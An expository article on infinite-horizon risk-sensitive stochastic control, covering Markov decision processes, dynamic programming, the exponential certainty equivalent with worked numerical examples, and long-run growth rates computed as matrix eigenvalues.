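# Risk-Sensitive Control on Infinite Horizons: The Fleming–McEneaney Formulation and Safe Decision Making

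## Controlled random processes and the expected-cost criterion

Stochastic control theory studies how to choose actions over time in a system that behaves partly at random, such as a machine that wears out or an aircraft in gusting wind. The designer models the system with probabilities, assigns a cost to what happens in it, and looks for a rule for choosing actions that keeps the cost low. The standard theory minimizes the expected cost, which is the average over the system's possible runs. Risk-sensitive control instead minimizes the average of an exponential of the total cost, which gives rare, very high-cost runs more weight than their frequency alone would. Biswas and Borkar (2023), in *Ergodic Risk-Sensitive Control*, trace the long-run version of the idea to Ronald Howard and James Matheson, who worked with systems that have finitely many states, and credit Peter Whittle's work in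 the 1980s with much of its later momentum. Wendell Fleming and William McEneaney developed it for systems that move continuously and never stop, taking most of their methods from the standard expected-cost theory.

### States, actions and policies

A system's state is a list of numbers that describes it at a given moment. In *Optimal Control*, a set of Oxford lecture notes, Cohen (2025) requires the state to contain enough information to calculate the cost at every time and to predict what comes next, so that remembering the past adds nothing. If the past does matter, the modeller can add the relevant part of it to the state, which makes the list longer.

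An early example comes from Richard Bellman's *A Markovian Decision Process* (1957). A machine makes items one after another, and several of its parts can fail, sometimes stopping the machine and sometimes only spoiling the items. The state is the number of items made since each part's last inspection. The operator's possible actions at each stage are to carry on, inspect a part, or replace it outright. Inspections, new parts, spoiled items and breakdowns all cost money, and the operator wants the lowest expected cost per item.

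Models of this kind are now called Markov decision processes. Such a process has a set of states, a set of actions for each state, transition probabilities $P(y\mid x,u)$ and a running cost $c(x,u)$. Here $P(y\mid x,u)$ is the probability that the next state is $y$ when the controller takes action $u$ in state $x$, and $c(x,u)$ is the cost of taking that action in that state for one step. "Markov" means that $P$ depends only on the present state and action.

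A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on what the controller has observed. A general policy may use the whole history, while a stationary policy uses only the current state and does not depend on the time. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) argued that rules are more practical than lists of decisions because someone who knows what to do in every state doesn't need to know the later decisions in advance. He added that when outcomes are random, going through all possible sequences of decisions is virtually impossible.

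Control theorists minimise costs, while researchers in reinforcement learning usually maximise rewards. For expected cost, the difference is only a change of sign, as Cohen remarks. But Biswas and Borkar warn that once the criterion contains an exponential, as in risk-sensitive control, maximising the reward is not the same problem as minimising the cost with the sign flipped.

### Diffusions

Unlike the machine, which moves in steps, a satellite moves continuously, so a model of it needs a source of randomness that acts over every time interval, however short. Brownian motion provides this randomness. Texas A&M's *Stochastic Optimal Control* (2023) describes it as a random walk in continuous time. It is named after Robert Brown, who noticed pollen particles moving randomly in water; Norbert Wiener supplied the mathematics. Its position at time $t$, written $w_t$, starts at zero and changes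 without jumps, and its movements over separate intervals are independent. The mean squared change between times $s$ and $t$ is $t-s$. *From Ticks to Flows* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in continuous environments, uses this scaling to define the process.

A controlled diffusion is a state that moves according to

$$dx = f(x,u)\,dt + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\sigma(x)\,dw .$$

The drift $f$ is the velocity the state would have without noise, and the controller acts through it. The noise coefficient $\sigma(x)$ sets the strength of the noise at each point, and the noise intensity $\varepsilon$ scales the noise everywhere. Over a short interval of length $h$, the drift moves the state by about $f h$, and the noise adds a normally distributed displacement with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon h}$.

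Because the noise scales with the square root of $h$, it dominates the drift over short intervals. With $f=\sigma=\varepsilon=1$ and $h=0.01$, the drift contributes 0.01 and the noise typically 0.1. Over an interval of 100, with the coefficients held constant, the drift contributes 100 and the noise typically 10. The path also has no velocity, because the noise divided by $h$ grows without bound as $h$ shrinks. This is why Todorov (2014) cautions against dividing the equation by $dt$ and treating it as an ordinary differential equation.

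In continuous time the running cost is a rate, and the total cost up to time $T$ is the integral of $c(x_t,u_t)$ plus any final cost. Fleming (2006) sets up the problem this way in *Risk Sensitive Stochastic Control and Differential Games*, but writes $\varepsilon$ where the equation above has $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

### Three ways to add up cost

A policy produces a stream of costs, and the designer has to turn the stream into one number. If the task has a known end, the natural choice is the expected total over the finite horizon,

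$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(x_t,u_t) + \Phi(x_T)\Big],$$

where $\Phi$ is a cost on the state in which the system finishes. A landing or a fixed production run fits this form. *Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov Decision Processes* (2021) notes that a system whose running time is unbounded or unknown needs something else, since the plain total may then be infinite.

One remedy is to discount later costs. The designer picks a factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1 and minimises $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\beta^t c(x_t,u_t)\big]$, which stays finite as long as the running cost is bounded. This suits problems in which later costs matter less, as with money that earns interest. The effective horizon is only about $1/(1-\beta)$ steps, according to *Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems via the Linear Programming Dual* (2019). With $\beta=0.99$, the horizon is about 100 steps, and a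 loss of 1,000,000 that occurs 1,000 steps from now counts as a loss of about 43 today.

The other remedy is the long-run average, also called the ergodic cost:

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(x_t,u_t)\Big].$$

The "lim sup" covers cases in which the average keeps oscillating. The average-cost criterion suits equipment and networks that run indefinitely, where there is no reason to give this year's costs more weight than next year's. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013) cites as an advantage that the designer need not supply a "seemingly arbitrary discount rate". However, the average ignores one-off costs, since a single loss of one million divided by $T$ tends to zero as $T$ grows. Under the usual conditions, the average does not depend on the starting state either.

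Like the long-run average, Fleming and McEneaney's infinite-horizon criterion divides by $T$ and lets $T$ grow, but it divides the logarithm of an expected exponential.

### Dynamic programming

Trying out every policy is hopeless even in small problems. Dynamic programming avoids it by working backwards from the end. Bellman's principle of optimality states that, whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal for the state that the first decision led to. So let $V_t(x)$ be the lowest expected cost from time $t$ onwards, starting in state $x$. Then

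$$V_t(x) = \min_u \Big[\,c(x,u) + \sum_y P(y\mid x,u)\,V_{t+1}(y)\Big].$$

This is the Bellman equation. The best cost from the current state is the cost of the present step plus the expected best cost from the next state, with the action chosen to minimize this sum.

As a simplified example, a machine is either good or worn and is rented for two days. Running it costs 0 when it is good and 2 when it is worn. A good machine that runs is worn the next day with probability one half, and a worn machine that runs stays worn. Servicing costs 4 and guarantees a good machine the next day. Returning a worn machine at the end costs 6. The calculation starts with the second day, when the only future cost is the return charge, and then uses the second day's results for the first.

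| Day | Machine | Run | Service | Best action and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | good | 0 + ½·6 = 3 | 4 + 0 = 4 | run, 3 |
| 2 | worn | 2 + 6 = 8 | 4 + 0 = 4 | service, 4 |
| 1 | good | 0 + ½·3 + ½·4 = 3.5 | 4 + 3 = 7 | run, 3.5 |
| 1 | worn | 2 + 4 = 6 | 4 + 3 = 7 | run, 6 |

The best action for a worn machine depends on the day. On the first day, it is better to postpone the service, because a machine serviced early has time to wear out again before it is returned. Filling in the table took four comparisons, whereas an exhaustive search would have to evaluate all 16 policies that assign an action to each day and condition. For a year's rental, there would be 730 comparisons and $2^{730}$ policies.

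With no last day there is nowhere to start working backwards, but the equation survives in another form. Bellman's 1957 theorem is that the best expected total over $N$ steps stays within a fixed distance of $Nr + h(x)$, where $r$ is the best long-run average and $h(x)$ measures how much better or worse it is to start in $x$. Substituting this into the Bellman equation gives

$$r + h(x) = \min_u \Big[\,c(x,u) + \sum_y P(y\mid x,u)\,h(y)\Big],$$

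in which time no longer appears, so a stationary policy is enough. If the machine above runs for ever with no return charge, the best policy is to service it whenever it is worn. It is then good on two days out of three, the average cost is 4/3 a day, and starting with a worn machine costs 8/3 more than starting with a good one. Bellman's proof assumed that every state can lead to every other in one step. He remarked that much weaker conditions will do, provided the system does not fall apart into two that never communicate.

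For a diffusion the counterpart of the Bellman equation is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation. The derivation, which *Quadratic Mean Field Games* (2017) sketches for physicists, splits off a first instant of length $dt$ and expands the value function $V$ around the present state. The average movement of the state is $f\,dt$. Its average square is $\varepsilon\sigma^2\,dt$, which is of the same order, so the second derivative of $V$ cannot be dropped as it would be in ordinary calculus. In one dimension the result is

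$$0 = \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \min_u\Big[c(x,u) + f(x,u)\frac{\partial V}{\partial x}\Big] + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\sigma(x)^2\,\frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial x^2}.$$

For the long-run average, the constant $r$ replaces $-\partial V/\partial t$, and $h$ replaces $V$. When $V$ is not smooth enough to have the derivatives in the equation, mathematicians use a weaker notion of solution, the viscosity solution. Bellman had the noise-free version of the equation in 1954 but put off the random case because conceptual questions were still open.

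### What the average leaves out

The expected-value criterion entered the theory of controlled random processes as a convention. Bellman wrote that when outcomes are random, it is in general meaningless to speak of maximising the return, and "we must agree" to judge a policy by some average. Fleming calls control under the expected-value criterion the risk-neutral case.

Suppose a plant can be run under two policies. The first costs 10 every day. The second costs 9 on ordinary days, but each day carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that raises that day's cost to 1,009. Both have a mean daily cost of 10, so they are equal under all three criteria. Over a year, the second policy has a 0.69 probability of no accident, in which case it costs less than the first. Otherwise it costs at least 635 more. The Bellman equation does not distinguish between the two policies,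 even though an operator who could not survive a bill of 1,009 would prefer the first.

If 1,009 understates the harm of the accident, the designer can fix this by raising the number, but that approach fails when the danger lies in how costs accumulate. Suppose that under one policy a fresh coin toss each day decides whether that day costs 0 or 20, and that under another a single toss on the first day decides the cost of every day. The cost of any given day has the same distribution under both policies, so their expected totals stay equal however the designer changes the daily costs. After 100 days both have a mean total of 1,000, but the standard deviation is 100 for the first and 1,000 for the second. The designer could include the running total in the state and penalize it heavily at the end, but only if the process ends.

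Biswas and Borkar report that adding a multiple of the variance to the mean, the obvious fix, causes trouble with dynamic programming. Suppose a fair coin is tossed. After heads the run costs 10 whatever the controller does, and after tails the controller can pay either 0 or 10. Paying 0 after tails gives a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, which add up to 30. Paying 10 gives a mean of 10 and no variance, for a total of 10. Before the toss, mean plus variance therefore favours paying 10 after tails, but once tails has come up, it favours paying 0. Working backwards thus fails to find the plan that was best at the start. Cohen says the recursion relies on the additive structure of the total cost, which ensures that a lower future cost always lowers the total, a property that mean plus variance lacks.

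Planning for the worst possible outcome would avoid averaging, but Fleming calls that approach "ultraconservative" because it treats every disturbance as equally likely. The problem is to find a criterion between these two extremes that accounts for the spread of the total cost and still lets a designer compute a policy for a system that runs indefinitely.

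## The exponential criterion and how it weighs risk

The exponential criterion applies an exponential function to the total cost before averaging it. Howard and Matheson's *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972) gives a method for computing policies based on this idea, for a decision maker who maximises rewards and has "constant risk sensitivity". Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, credit that paper with giving the field its name.

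### Certainty equivalents

The certainty equivalent of a random cost $C$ is the fixed sum that a decision maker would find exactly as bad as facing $C$. Fleming computes it with an increasing function $F$ that measures how bad each cost is. He averages $F(C)$ over the possible outcomes and then converts the average back into a cost:

$$\text{certainty equivalent of } C = F^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}[F(C)]\big).$$

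With $F(z)=z$, the certainty equivalent is the mean. If $F$ curves upwards, each further unit of cost adds a larger penalty than the one before, and the certainty equivalent lies above the mean. Fleming measures the curvature by the ratio $|F''(z)|/F'(z)$, which he calls the coefficient of risk sensitivity and economists call the Arrow–Pratt coefficient of absolute risk aversion. For most functions the ratio depends on the cost. With $F(z)=z^2$, for example, it is $1/z$, so risk aversion falls as the cost grows.

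With $F(z)=e^{\theta z}$ and $\theta>0$, the ratio equals $\theta$ at every cost. The result is the exponential certainty equivalent, or entropic risk measure:

$$\mathcal{E}_\theta(C) = \frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta C}\big].$$

The number $\theta$ is the risk parameter. A policy that minimises $\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta C}]$ also minimises $\mathcal{E}_\theta(C)$, because the logarithm preserves order, but only $\mathcal{E}_\theta(C)$ is in the same units as the cost. In $\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta C}]$, an outcome that costs $k$ more than an equally likely one gets $e^{\theta k}$ times the weight. At $\theta=0.01$, the weight doubles with about every 69 additional units of cost.

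This is enough to distinguish the two coin-tossing policies, which both have an expected total cost of 1,000 over 100 days. At $\theta=0.001$, the certainty equivalent is 1,005 for the policy with a fresh toss each day and 1,434 for the policy that sets every day's cost with a single toss.

### From the mean to the worst case

For small $\theta$, the certainty equivalent is close to the mean plus a multiple of the variance. To see this, expand the exponential as $1+\theta C+\tfrac12\theta^2C^2+\dots$ and average each term. Then take the logarithm, using $\log(1+z)=z-\tfrac12 z^2+\dots$, and divide by $\theta$. Collecting powers of $\theta$ gives

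$$\mathcal{E}_\theta(C) = \mathbb{E}[C] + \frac{\theta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(C) + \frac{\theta^2}{6}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\mathbb{E}C)^3\big] + \dots$$

The third term is positive when the distribution has a long tail of high costs, so two policies with the same mean and variance can have different certainty equivalents. If $C$ has a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then $\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta C}]=e^{\theta\mu+\theta^2\sigma^2/2}$, so every term after the variance term is zero and the certainty equivalent is exactly $\mu+\tfrac12\theta\sigma^2$.

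As $\theta\to0$, only the mean remains. For the opposite limit, suppose the highest possible cost is $M$ and it occurs with probability $p$. The average of $e^{\theta C}$ is then at least $p\,e^{\theta M}$ and at most $e^{\theta M}$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\theta$ gives

$$M-\frac{1}{\theta}\log\frac{1}{p}\ \le\ \mathcal{E}_\theta(C)\ \le\ M .$$

The two bounds meet as $\theta\to\infty$, however small $p$ is, and the criterion becomes worst-case planning. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, prove the same limits for all bounded costs and show that the certainty equivalent never falls as $\theta$ rises. Fleming also considers disturbances whose probabilities shrink exponentially as $\theta$ grows. In his limit, the controller still plans against the worst disturbance but first subtracts a penalty for how unlikely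 it is.

A negative $\theta$ makes the criterion risk-seeking. The weight $e^{\theta C}$ then falls as the cost rises, so low-cost runs dominate the average and the certainty equivalent lies below the mean. As $\theta\to-\infty$, the certainty equivalent tends to the lowest possible cost. A controller that minimises it will accept a higher mean cost in exchange for a wider spread. The sign convention varies between papers. When rewards are maximised instead, the exponent often keeps its plus sign, and a negative parameter then means risk aversion.

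### A sure cost against a rare large one

Suppose an operator has two options. Option S costs 12 for certain. Option R costs 10 with probability 0.999 and 1,000 with probability 0.001, so its mean is 10.99 and its variance about 979. The certainty equivalent of S is 12 whatever $\theta$ is, and that of R is

$$\frac{1}{\theta}\log\big(0.999\,e^{10\theta}+0.001\,e^{1000\theta}\big).$$

| θ | Certainty equivalent of R | Mean plus θ/2 times variance | Better option by certainty equivalent |
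|---|---|---|---|
| → 0 | 10.99 | 10.99 | R |
| 0.001 | 11.69 | 11.48 | R |
| 0.002 | 13.11 | 11.97 | S |
| 0.01 | 314.1 | 15.9 | S |
| 0.1 | 930.9 | 59.9 | S |

The preference switches from R to S at about $\theta=0.0013$. It switches only once, because the certainty equivalent of R rises with $\theta$ while that of S is constant. At $\theta=0.01$, the outcome of 1,000 weighs about 20,000 times as much per unit of probability as the outcome of 10, and it supplies 95% of the average exponential even though its probability is only 0.001. At $\theta=-0.01$, R has a certainty equivalent of 10.10, so a risk-seeking operator almost ignores the accident.

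The variance approximation, in the third column, can be very inaccurate. It puts the switch at about $\theta=0.0021$, so it picks the wrong option at $\theta=0.002$. At $\theta=0.01$ its estimate is too low by a factor of about twenty. The approximation is good only when $\theta$ times the spread of the cost is small, and here the two outcomes of R differ by 990.

### The units of θ

The exponent $\theta C$ must be a pure number, so $\theta$ has units of one over cost. If C is in dollars, $\theta=0.01$ means 0.01 per dollar. If an engineer starts recording the same costs in cents, keeping the same preferences requires dividing $\theta$ by 100, to 0.0001. Leaving it at 0.01 would make $\theta$ equivalent to 1 per dollar and raise the certainty equivalent of R from \$314 to \$993. A value of $\theta$ copied from another application therefore means little without the scale of the costs there.

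A designer could choose $\theta$ by asking what sure cost would be as bad as R. An answer of 12 implies $\theta\approx0.0013$, 20 implies 0.0037, and 100 implies 0.0068. A fivefold increase in $\theta$ thus raises the equivalent sure cost from just above the mean of R to about nine times the mean, which is hard to foresee from the value of $\theta$ alone.

Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, concede that the parameter is hard to interpret and propose to avoid choosing it in advance. Their method computes the optimal policies for the whole range of parameter values, and the designer can then pick the one that does best on a more familiar measure, such as the probability of missing a target. They report that this policy closely approximates the one that optimises the measure directly, which takes much more computation to find.

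### Working backwards with products

Dynamic programming still applies under the exponential criterion, with products in place of sums. Let $W_t(x)$ be the lowest achievable value of $\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta\times\text{cost from time }t\text{ on}}]$, starting in state $x$. At the final time $T$, only the final cost $\Phi(x)$ remains, so $W_T(x)=e^{\theta\Phi(x)}$.

At an earlier time, the remaining cost is $c(x,u)$ plus everything that comes later. The exponential of this sum is $e^{\theta c(x,u)}$ times the exponential of the later cost. The controller knows the first factor as soon as it chooses $u$, so that factor comes outside the average:

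$$W_t(x) = \min_u\ e^{\theta c(x,u)}\sum_y P(y\mid x,u)\,W_{t+1}(y).$$

Every factor that multiplies $W_{t+1}(y)$ is nonnegative, so lowering the later average in any one state never raises the total. The controller can therefore solve each later state separately before solving the present one.

To get back to units of cost, write $V_t=\frac1\theta\log W_t$. Then

$$V_t(x) = \min_u\Big[\,c(x,u)+\frac1\theta\log\sum_y P(y\mid x,u)\,e^{\theta V_{t+1}(y)}\Big].$$

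This is the ordinary Bellman equation with the expected future cost replaced by its certainty equivalent. For negative $\theta$ the second equation still holds, but the first needs a maximum instead of a minimum.

The earlier example of the machine rented for two days shows the difference. With $\theta=0.5$, the exponential of $\theta$ times the cost is 2.72 for running the machine worn (cost 2), 7.39 for a service (cost 4) and 20.09 for returning it worn (cost 6). The two middle columns below give the resulting average exponentials.

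| Day | Machine | Run | Service | Best action and certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | good | ½·1 + ½·20.09 = 10.5 | 7.39·1 = 7.4 | service, 4 |
| 2 | worn | 2.72·20.09 = 54.6 | 7.39·1 = 7.4 | service, 4 |
| 1 | good | ½·7.39 + ½·7.39 = 7.4 | 7.39·7.39 = 54.6 | run, 4 |
| 1 | worn | 2.72·7.39 = 20.1 | 7.39·7.39 = 54.6 | run, 6 |

The risk-neutral and risk-averse policies differ only when the machine is good on the second day. The risk-neutral policy runs it, with an even chance of incurring the return charge. Starting from a good machine, that policy costs 0, 4 or 6 with probabilities of one quarter, one half and one quarter, which averages 3.5. The risk-averse policy always costs exactly 4, which is 0.5 more on average but removes the uncertainty. The exponential criterion gives the risk-neutral policy below $\theta\approx0.24$ and the risk-averse policy above it.

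### Why mean plus variance has no such recursion

Since the first two terms of the expansion are the mean and a multiple of the variance, it might seem simpler to stop there. But the variance does not break up state by state. If $x_1$ is the next state, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(C)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(C\mid x_1)\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[C\mid x_1]\big).$$

The second term measures how much the expected costs differ between the possible next states. The best plan for one next state therefore depends on what the controller would do in the others, including those it never reaches. This is why the best plan before the toss in the earlier example was to incur a cost of 10 after tails, but this was no longer best once tails had come up.

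Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, show that a decision maker who has had unexpectedly large rewards early on may deliberately seek losses later to keep the variance down. In their example, the first stage gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the decision maker chooses a reward of 0 or 1 in the second. If the variance must be zero, the best policy takes 1 after a first reward of 0, and 0 after a first reward of 1. This policy gives up an available reward half the time and requires memory of the first reward.

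They also prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Their proof starts from the question of whether a list of positive integers can be split into two groups with equal sums. They build a process that stops at once with probability one half and otherwise passes through one state per number, where the decision maker either gains or loses that amount. The variance can be zero only if the gains and losses cancel exactly, so deciding whether a zero-variance policy exists answers the question about the list. By contrast, the exponential recursion has the same number of steps as the risk-neutral one.

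### Adding a sure cost

The recursion works because an exponential turns a sure addition to the cost into a common factor. If $k$ is a fixed amount, then $e^{\theta(C+k)}=e^{\theta k}e^{\theta C}$, and so

$$\mathcal{E}_\theta(C+k)=\mathcal{E}_\theta(C)+k .$$

Adding the same sure cost to every option raises all their certainty equivalents equally and never changes the choice. Howard and Matheson started from this assumption, called the delta property, according to a reader's summary of their article, *[Paper Note] Risk-sensitive Markov decision processes* (2024). This means a controller need not keep track of how much a run has already cost, although critics dispute whether someone close to ruin should choose in the same way as someone who has lost nothing.

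Most other functions lack the property. With $F(z)=z^2$, the certainty equivalent of R is 33.2, so the operator prefers S at 12. If the operator has already spent 1,000, S gives a sure total of 1,012 and R has a certainty equivalent of 1,011.5, so the operator prefers R. A policy based on this function would have to depend on past spending. Bäuerle and Rieder handle such cases in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (2014) by adding the running total to the state, which makes the problem an ordinary Markov decision process again. The resulting problem is larger because each physical state must be paired with every possible running total.

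### Results that single out the exponential

Two theorems show that the exponential is almost the only measure with these advantages. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) ask which measures of total reward a planner can optimise by working backwards from the end, choosing in each state the action that scores best on the measure. They let the planner carry the full probability distribution of future reward from step to step, which is more information than a practical algorithm would have. They require the method to find the optimum in every undiscounted Markov decision process with a finite horizon.

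Working backwards from the last step is sure to pick the right action only if the measure used to rank plans has two properties. The first is independence, which means that if plan A beats plan B, then a lottery that gives A or some third plan must beat the same lottery with B in place of A. The second is the translation property, which means that adding the same certain amount to the outcomes of two plans does not reverse the preference between them. The proof constructs a two-step problem for each property in which working backwards picks the wrong action if the property fails.

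For a continuous measure, independence implies that it ranks plans by the average of some function $f$, by a classical theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The translation property then determines the shape of $f$. Let $\phi(h)$ be the sure amount that is as good as an even chance of 0 or $h$. If a sure addition $x$ makes no difference, then

$$f\big(x+\phi(h)\big)=\tfrac12 f(x)+\tfrac12 f(x+h)\qquad\text{for every }x.$$

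Differentiating twice with respect to $h$ and then setting $h=0$ gives $f''(x)=\beta f'(x)$, where $\beta$ is the same constant for every $x$. The solutions are exponentials and straight lines, and the straight lines give the mean. The equation also requires Fleming's coefficient of risk sensitivity to be constant.

The mean and the exponential certainty equivalents are the only continuous measures that qualify, apart from rescalings that rank plans in the same order. A measure is continuous here if a small shift in the distribution of the total changes it only slightly, where the size of the shift is the average distance the probability has to move. Quantiles are not continuous in this sense, so the theorem does not cover them, but Marthe and colleagues point out that quantiles also fail independence.

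Kupper and Schachermayer reach a similar conclusion without mentioning actions or policies. They study how a person should value a bounded random amount as information arrives. In terms of costs, they assume that a higher cost never gets a lower value, that a cost of zero has value zero, and that an amount already known adds exactly itself to the value. They then add three conditions:

- The value at the start depends only on the probability distribution of the cost.
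- Valuing the cost tomorrow, and then valuing tomorrow's answer today, gives the same result as valuing the cost today.
- Any positive cost that can happen with positive probability has a value above zero.

The second condition is time consistency. The exponential certainty equivalent satisfies it because averaging $e^{\theta C}$ within each possible situation tomorrow, and then over those situations, gives the overall average. The theorem is that every valuation meeting all the conditions is an exponential certainty equivalent with a single fixed $\theta$, if the mean counts as $\theta=0$ and the worst case as $\theta=\infty$. If the value of a mixture of two costs must also never be worse than the same mixture of their values, $\theta$ cannot be negative. The setting assumes that fresh, independent randomness is available at every step.

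The proof starts with a small coin toss between $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$, whose value determines a $\theta$. Kupper and Schachermayer then build a random walk from many such tosses, with a sure correction at each step that cancels the toss's value, and stop it at chosen moments so that its final position has nearly the same distribution as any given bounded cost. Time consistency fixes the value of the stopped walk, which has to agree with the exponential formula for that $\theta$.

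The theorem also implies that a designer who uses a different criterion must give up either time consistency or dependence on the distribution of total cost alone. Conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst fraction of outcomes, depends only on the distribution but is not time consistent. A designer can restore consistency by applying such a measure afresh at every step, an approach that Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz review. But the resulting value then also depends on when the uncertainty resolves, so two plans with the same distribution of total cost may get different values.

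### The trouble with discounting

Neither theorem extends the exponential's advantage to discounted costs. At step $t$, the remaining discounted cost is $\beta^t$ times that of a process starting afresh, so the exponent contains $\theta\beta^t$ instead of $\theta$. With $\beta=0.99$, the effective risk parameter falls to about a tenth of its initial value after 229 steps. The controller becomes steadily less risk-averse, so its best action in a given state can depend on how long the process has been running.

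Biswas and Borkar report that researchers get around this by treating the risk parameter as an additional variable, and Marthe and colleagues note that the resulting policy is no longer stationary. A designer who wants one fixed rule for a system that never stops therefore has reason to leave the costs undiscounted. The certainty equivalent of the total cost then usually grows without limit, but it can grow at a steady rate. When the costs of different days are independent, their certainty equivalents add. With a new coin toss each day, the certainty equivalent for 100 days is therefore 100 times that for one day, and the amount per day stays at 10.05 however long the system runs.

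## Long-run growth rates in finite Markov chains

The certainty equivalents of single steps add up when the steps are independent, but most systems have memory: a machine that is worn today will probably be worn tomorrow. The certainty equivalent per step still settles down, however, if the system has finitely many states and can get from any of them to any other. Its limit is the growth rate,

$$\Lambda(\theta)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{\theta T}\log \mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\Big(\theta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}c(x_t,u_t)\Big)\Big].$$

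Some papers, such as *On the Convergence of Modified Policy Iteration in Risk Sensitive Exponential Cost* (Murthy, Moharrami and Srikant, 2023), leave out the division by $\theta$, so it helps to check each paper's definition before comparing numbers.

### The growth rate as an eigenvalue

Fix a stationary policy, so that the system moves from state $i$ to state $j$ with probability $P(i,j)$ and pays $c(i)$ for each step in state $i$. Let $m_T(i)$ be the average of $e^{\theta\times\text{cost}}$ over $T$ steps from state $i$. With no actions left to choose, the recursion for the exponential criterion becomes

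$$m_T(i)=\sum_j M(i,j)\,m_{T-1}(j),\qquad M(i,j)=P(i,j)\,e^{\theta c(i)},\qquad m_0(i)=1.$$

Each extra step in the horizon therefore adds one multiplication by the matrix $M$. The entries of $M$ are nonnegative, so if every state can reach every other, the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees a positive eigenvalue $\rho$ that no other eigenvalue exceeds in absolute value, and a corresponding eigenvector $\psi$ whose entries are all positive.

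Because $\psi$ is positive, there are constants $a,b>0$ with $a\psi(i)\le 1\le b\psi(i)$ for every state. Multiplying by a nonnegative matrix preserves inequalities, so after $T$ multiplications

$$a\,\rho^T\psi(i)\ \le\ m_T(i)\ \le\ b\,\rho^T\psi(i).$$

When we take logarithms and divide by $\theta T$, the contributions of $a$, $b$ and $\psi(i)$ vanish as $T\to\infty$, leaving $\Lambda(\theta)=\frac1\theta\log\rho$. The starting state changes the total only by a bounded amount. The function $\psi$ describes this effect, much as $h$ does for the ordinary average cost.

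### Two chains with the same average

Suppose a system is in a good state, which costs 0 per step, or a bad state, which costs 1. Chain A enters the bad state often and leaves it quickly. Chain B enters and leaves it at a tenth of those rates.

| | Chain A | Chain B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of entering the bad state | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Probability of leaving it | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Mean length of a bad spell | 1.1 steps | 11.1 steps |
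| Average cost per step | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Growth rate at θ = 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.299 |
| Growth rate at θ = 1 | 0.159 | 0.906 |

In chain A, the next state is bad with probability 0.1 whatever the present state is. The costs of successive steps are therefore independent, and $\rho=0.9+0.1e^\theta$. For chain B, the matrix is

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.99 & 0.01\\ 0.09\,e^\theta & 0.91\,e^\theta\end{pmatrix},$$

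and $\rho$ is the larger root of $\rho^2-(0.99+0.91e^\theta)\rho+0.9e^\theta=0$. At $\theta=1$ this gives $\rho=2.475$, whose logarithm is 0.906.

Chain B is much worse because its bad spells are long. Each further step in the bad state has probability 0.91 and multiplies the exponential by $e^\theta$. At $\theta=1$ the product of these factors is 2.47, so longer spells contribute more to the expectation even though they are less likely. Runs that enter the bad state and never leave it would alone give a growth rate of $1+\log 0.91\approx0.906$. In chain A the product is only 0.27, so long spells contribute little.

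The growth rate can also be found from the cycles between the system's returns to a fixed state. Di Masi and Stettner, in *Infinite horizon risk sensitive control of discrete time Markov processes*, use such cycles to characterise it for a much wider class of processes. For a finite chain, subtract a constant $\lambda$ from the cost of each step. The growth rate is the value of $\lambda$ at which the average of $e^{\theta\times(\text{total adjusted cost})}$ over one cycle equals 1. In chain B, each step of a bad spell has adjusted cost $1-\lambda$, and the average is finite only if $0.91\,e^{\theta(1-\lambda)}<1$. At $\theta=1$, this condition alone requires $\lambda$ to be above 0.9057, and the growth rate is 0.9064.

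Multiplying each $P(i,j)$ by the eigenvector entry $\psi(j)$ and rescaling each row to sum to 1 gives what Biswas and Borkar call the twisted kernel. It describes how the system typically behaves in the runs that contribute most of the exponential average. Under the twisted kernel at $\theta=1$, chain A spends 23% of its time in the bad state and chain B spends 99.9%. Even at $\theta=0.1$, chain B spends 62% of its time there, compared with 10% under $P$.

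The variance accounts for only part of the gap. Over a long horizon, the variance of the total cost grows by 0.09 per step in chain A and 1.71 in chain B. At $\theta=0.1$, the mean plus $\theta/2$ times the variance is 0.1045 per step for A, which is accurate. For B it is 0.186, well below the actual value of 0.299. The rest comes from the long upper tail of B's total cost.

The difference is large enough to change decisions. If chain A required a maintenance contract at 0.1 per step, its average would be 0.2 and a risk-neutral operator would choose B. Because its cost is certain, the contract would also raise A's growth rate by 0.1. An operator using the growth rate would prefer A when $\theta$ is between about 0.067 and 22. Above 22, A's advantage is smaller than the price of the contract because both chains' growth rates approach the worst case of 1 per step.

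### Choosing actions

When the controller chooses actions, the eigenvalue equation acquires a minimum:

$$e^{\theta\lambda}\,\psi(x)=\min_u\ e^{\theta c(x,u)}\sum_y P(y\mid x,u)\,\psi(y).$$

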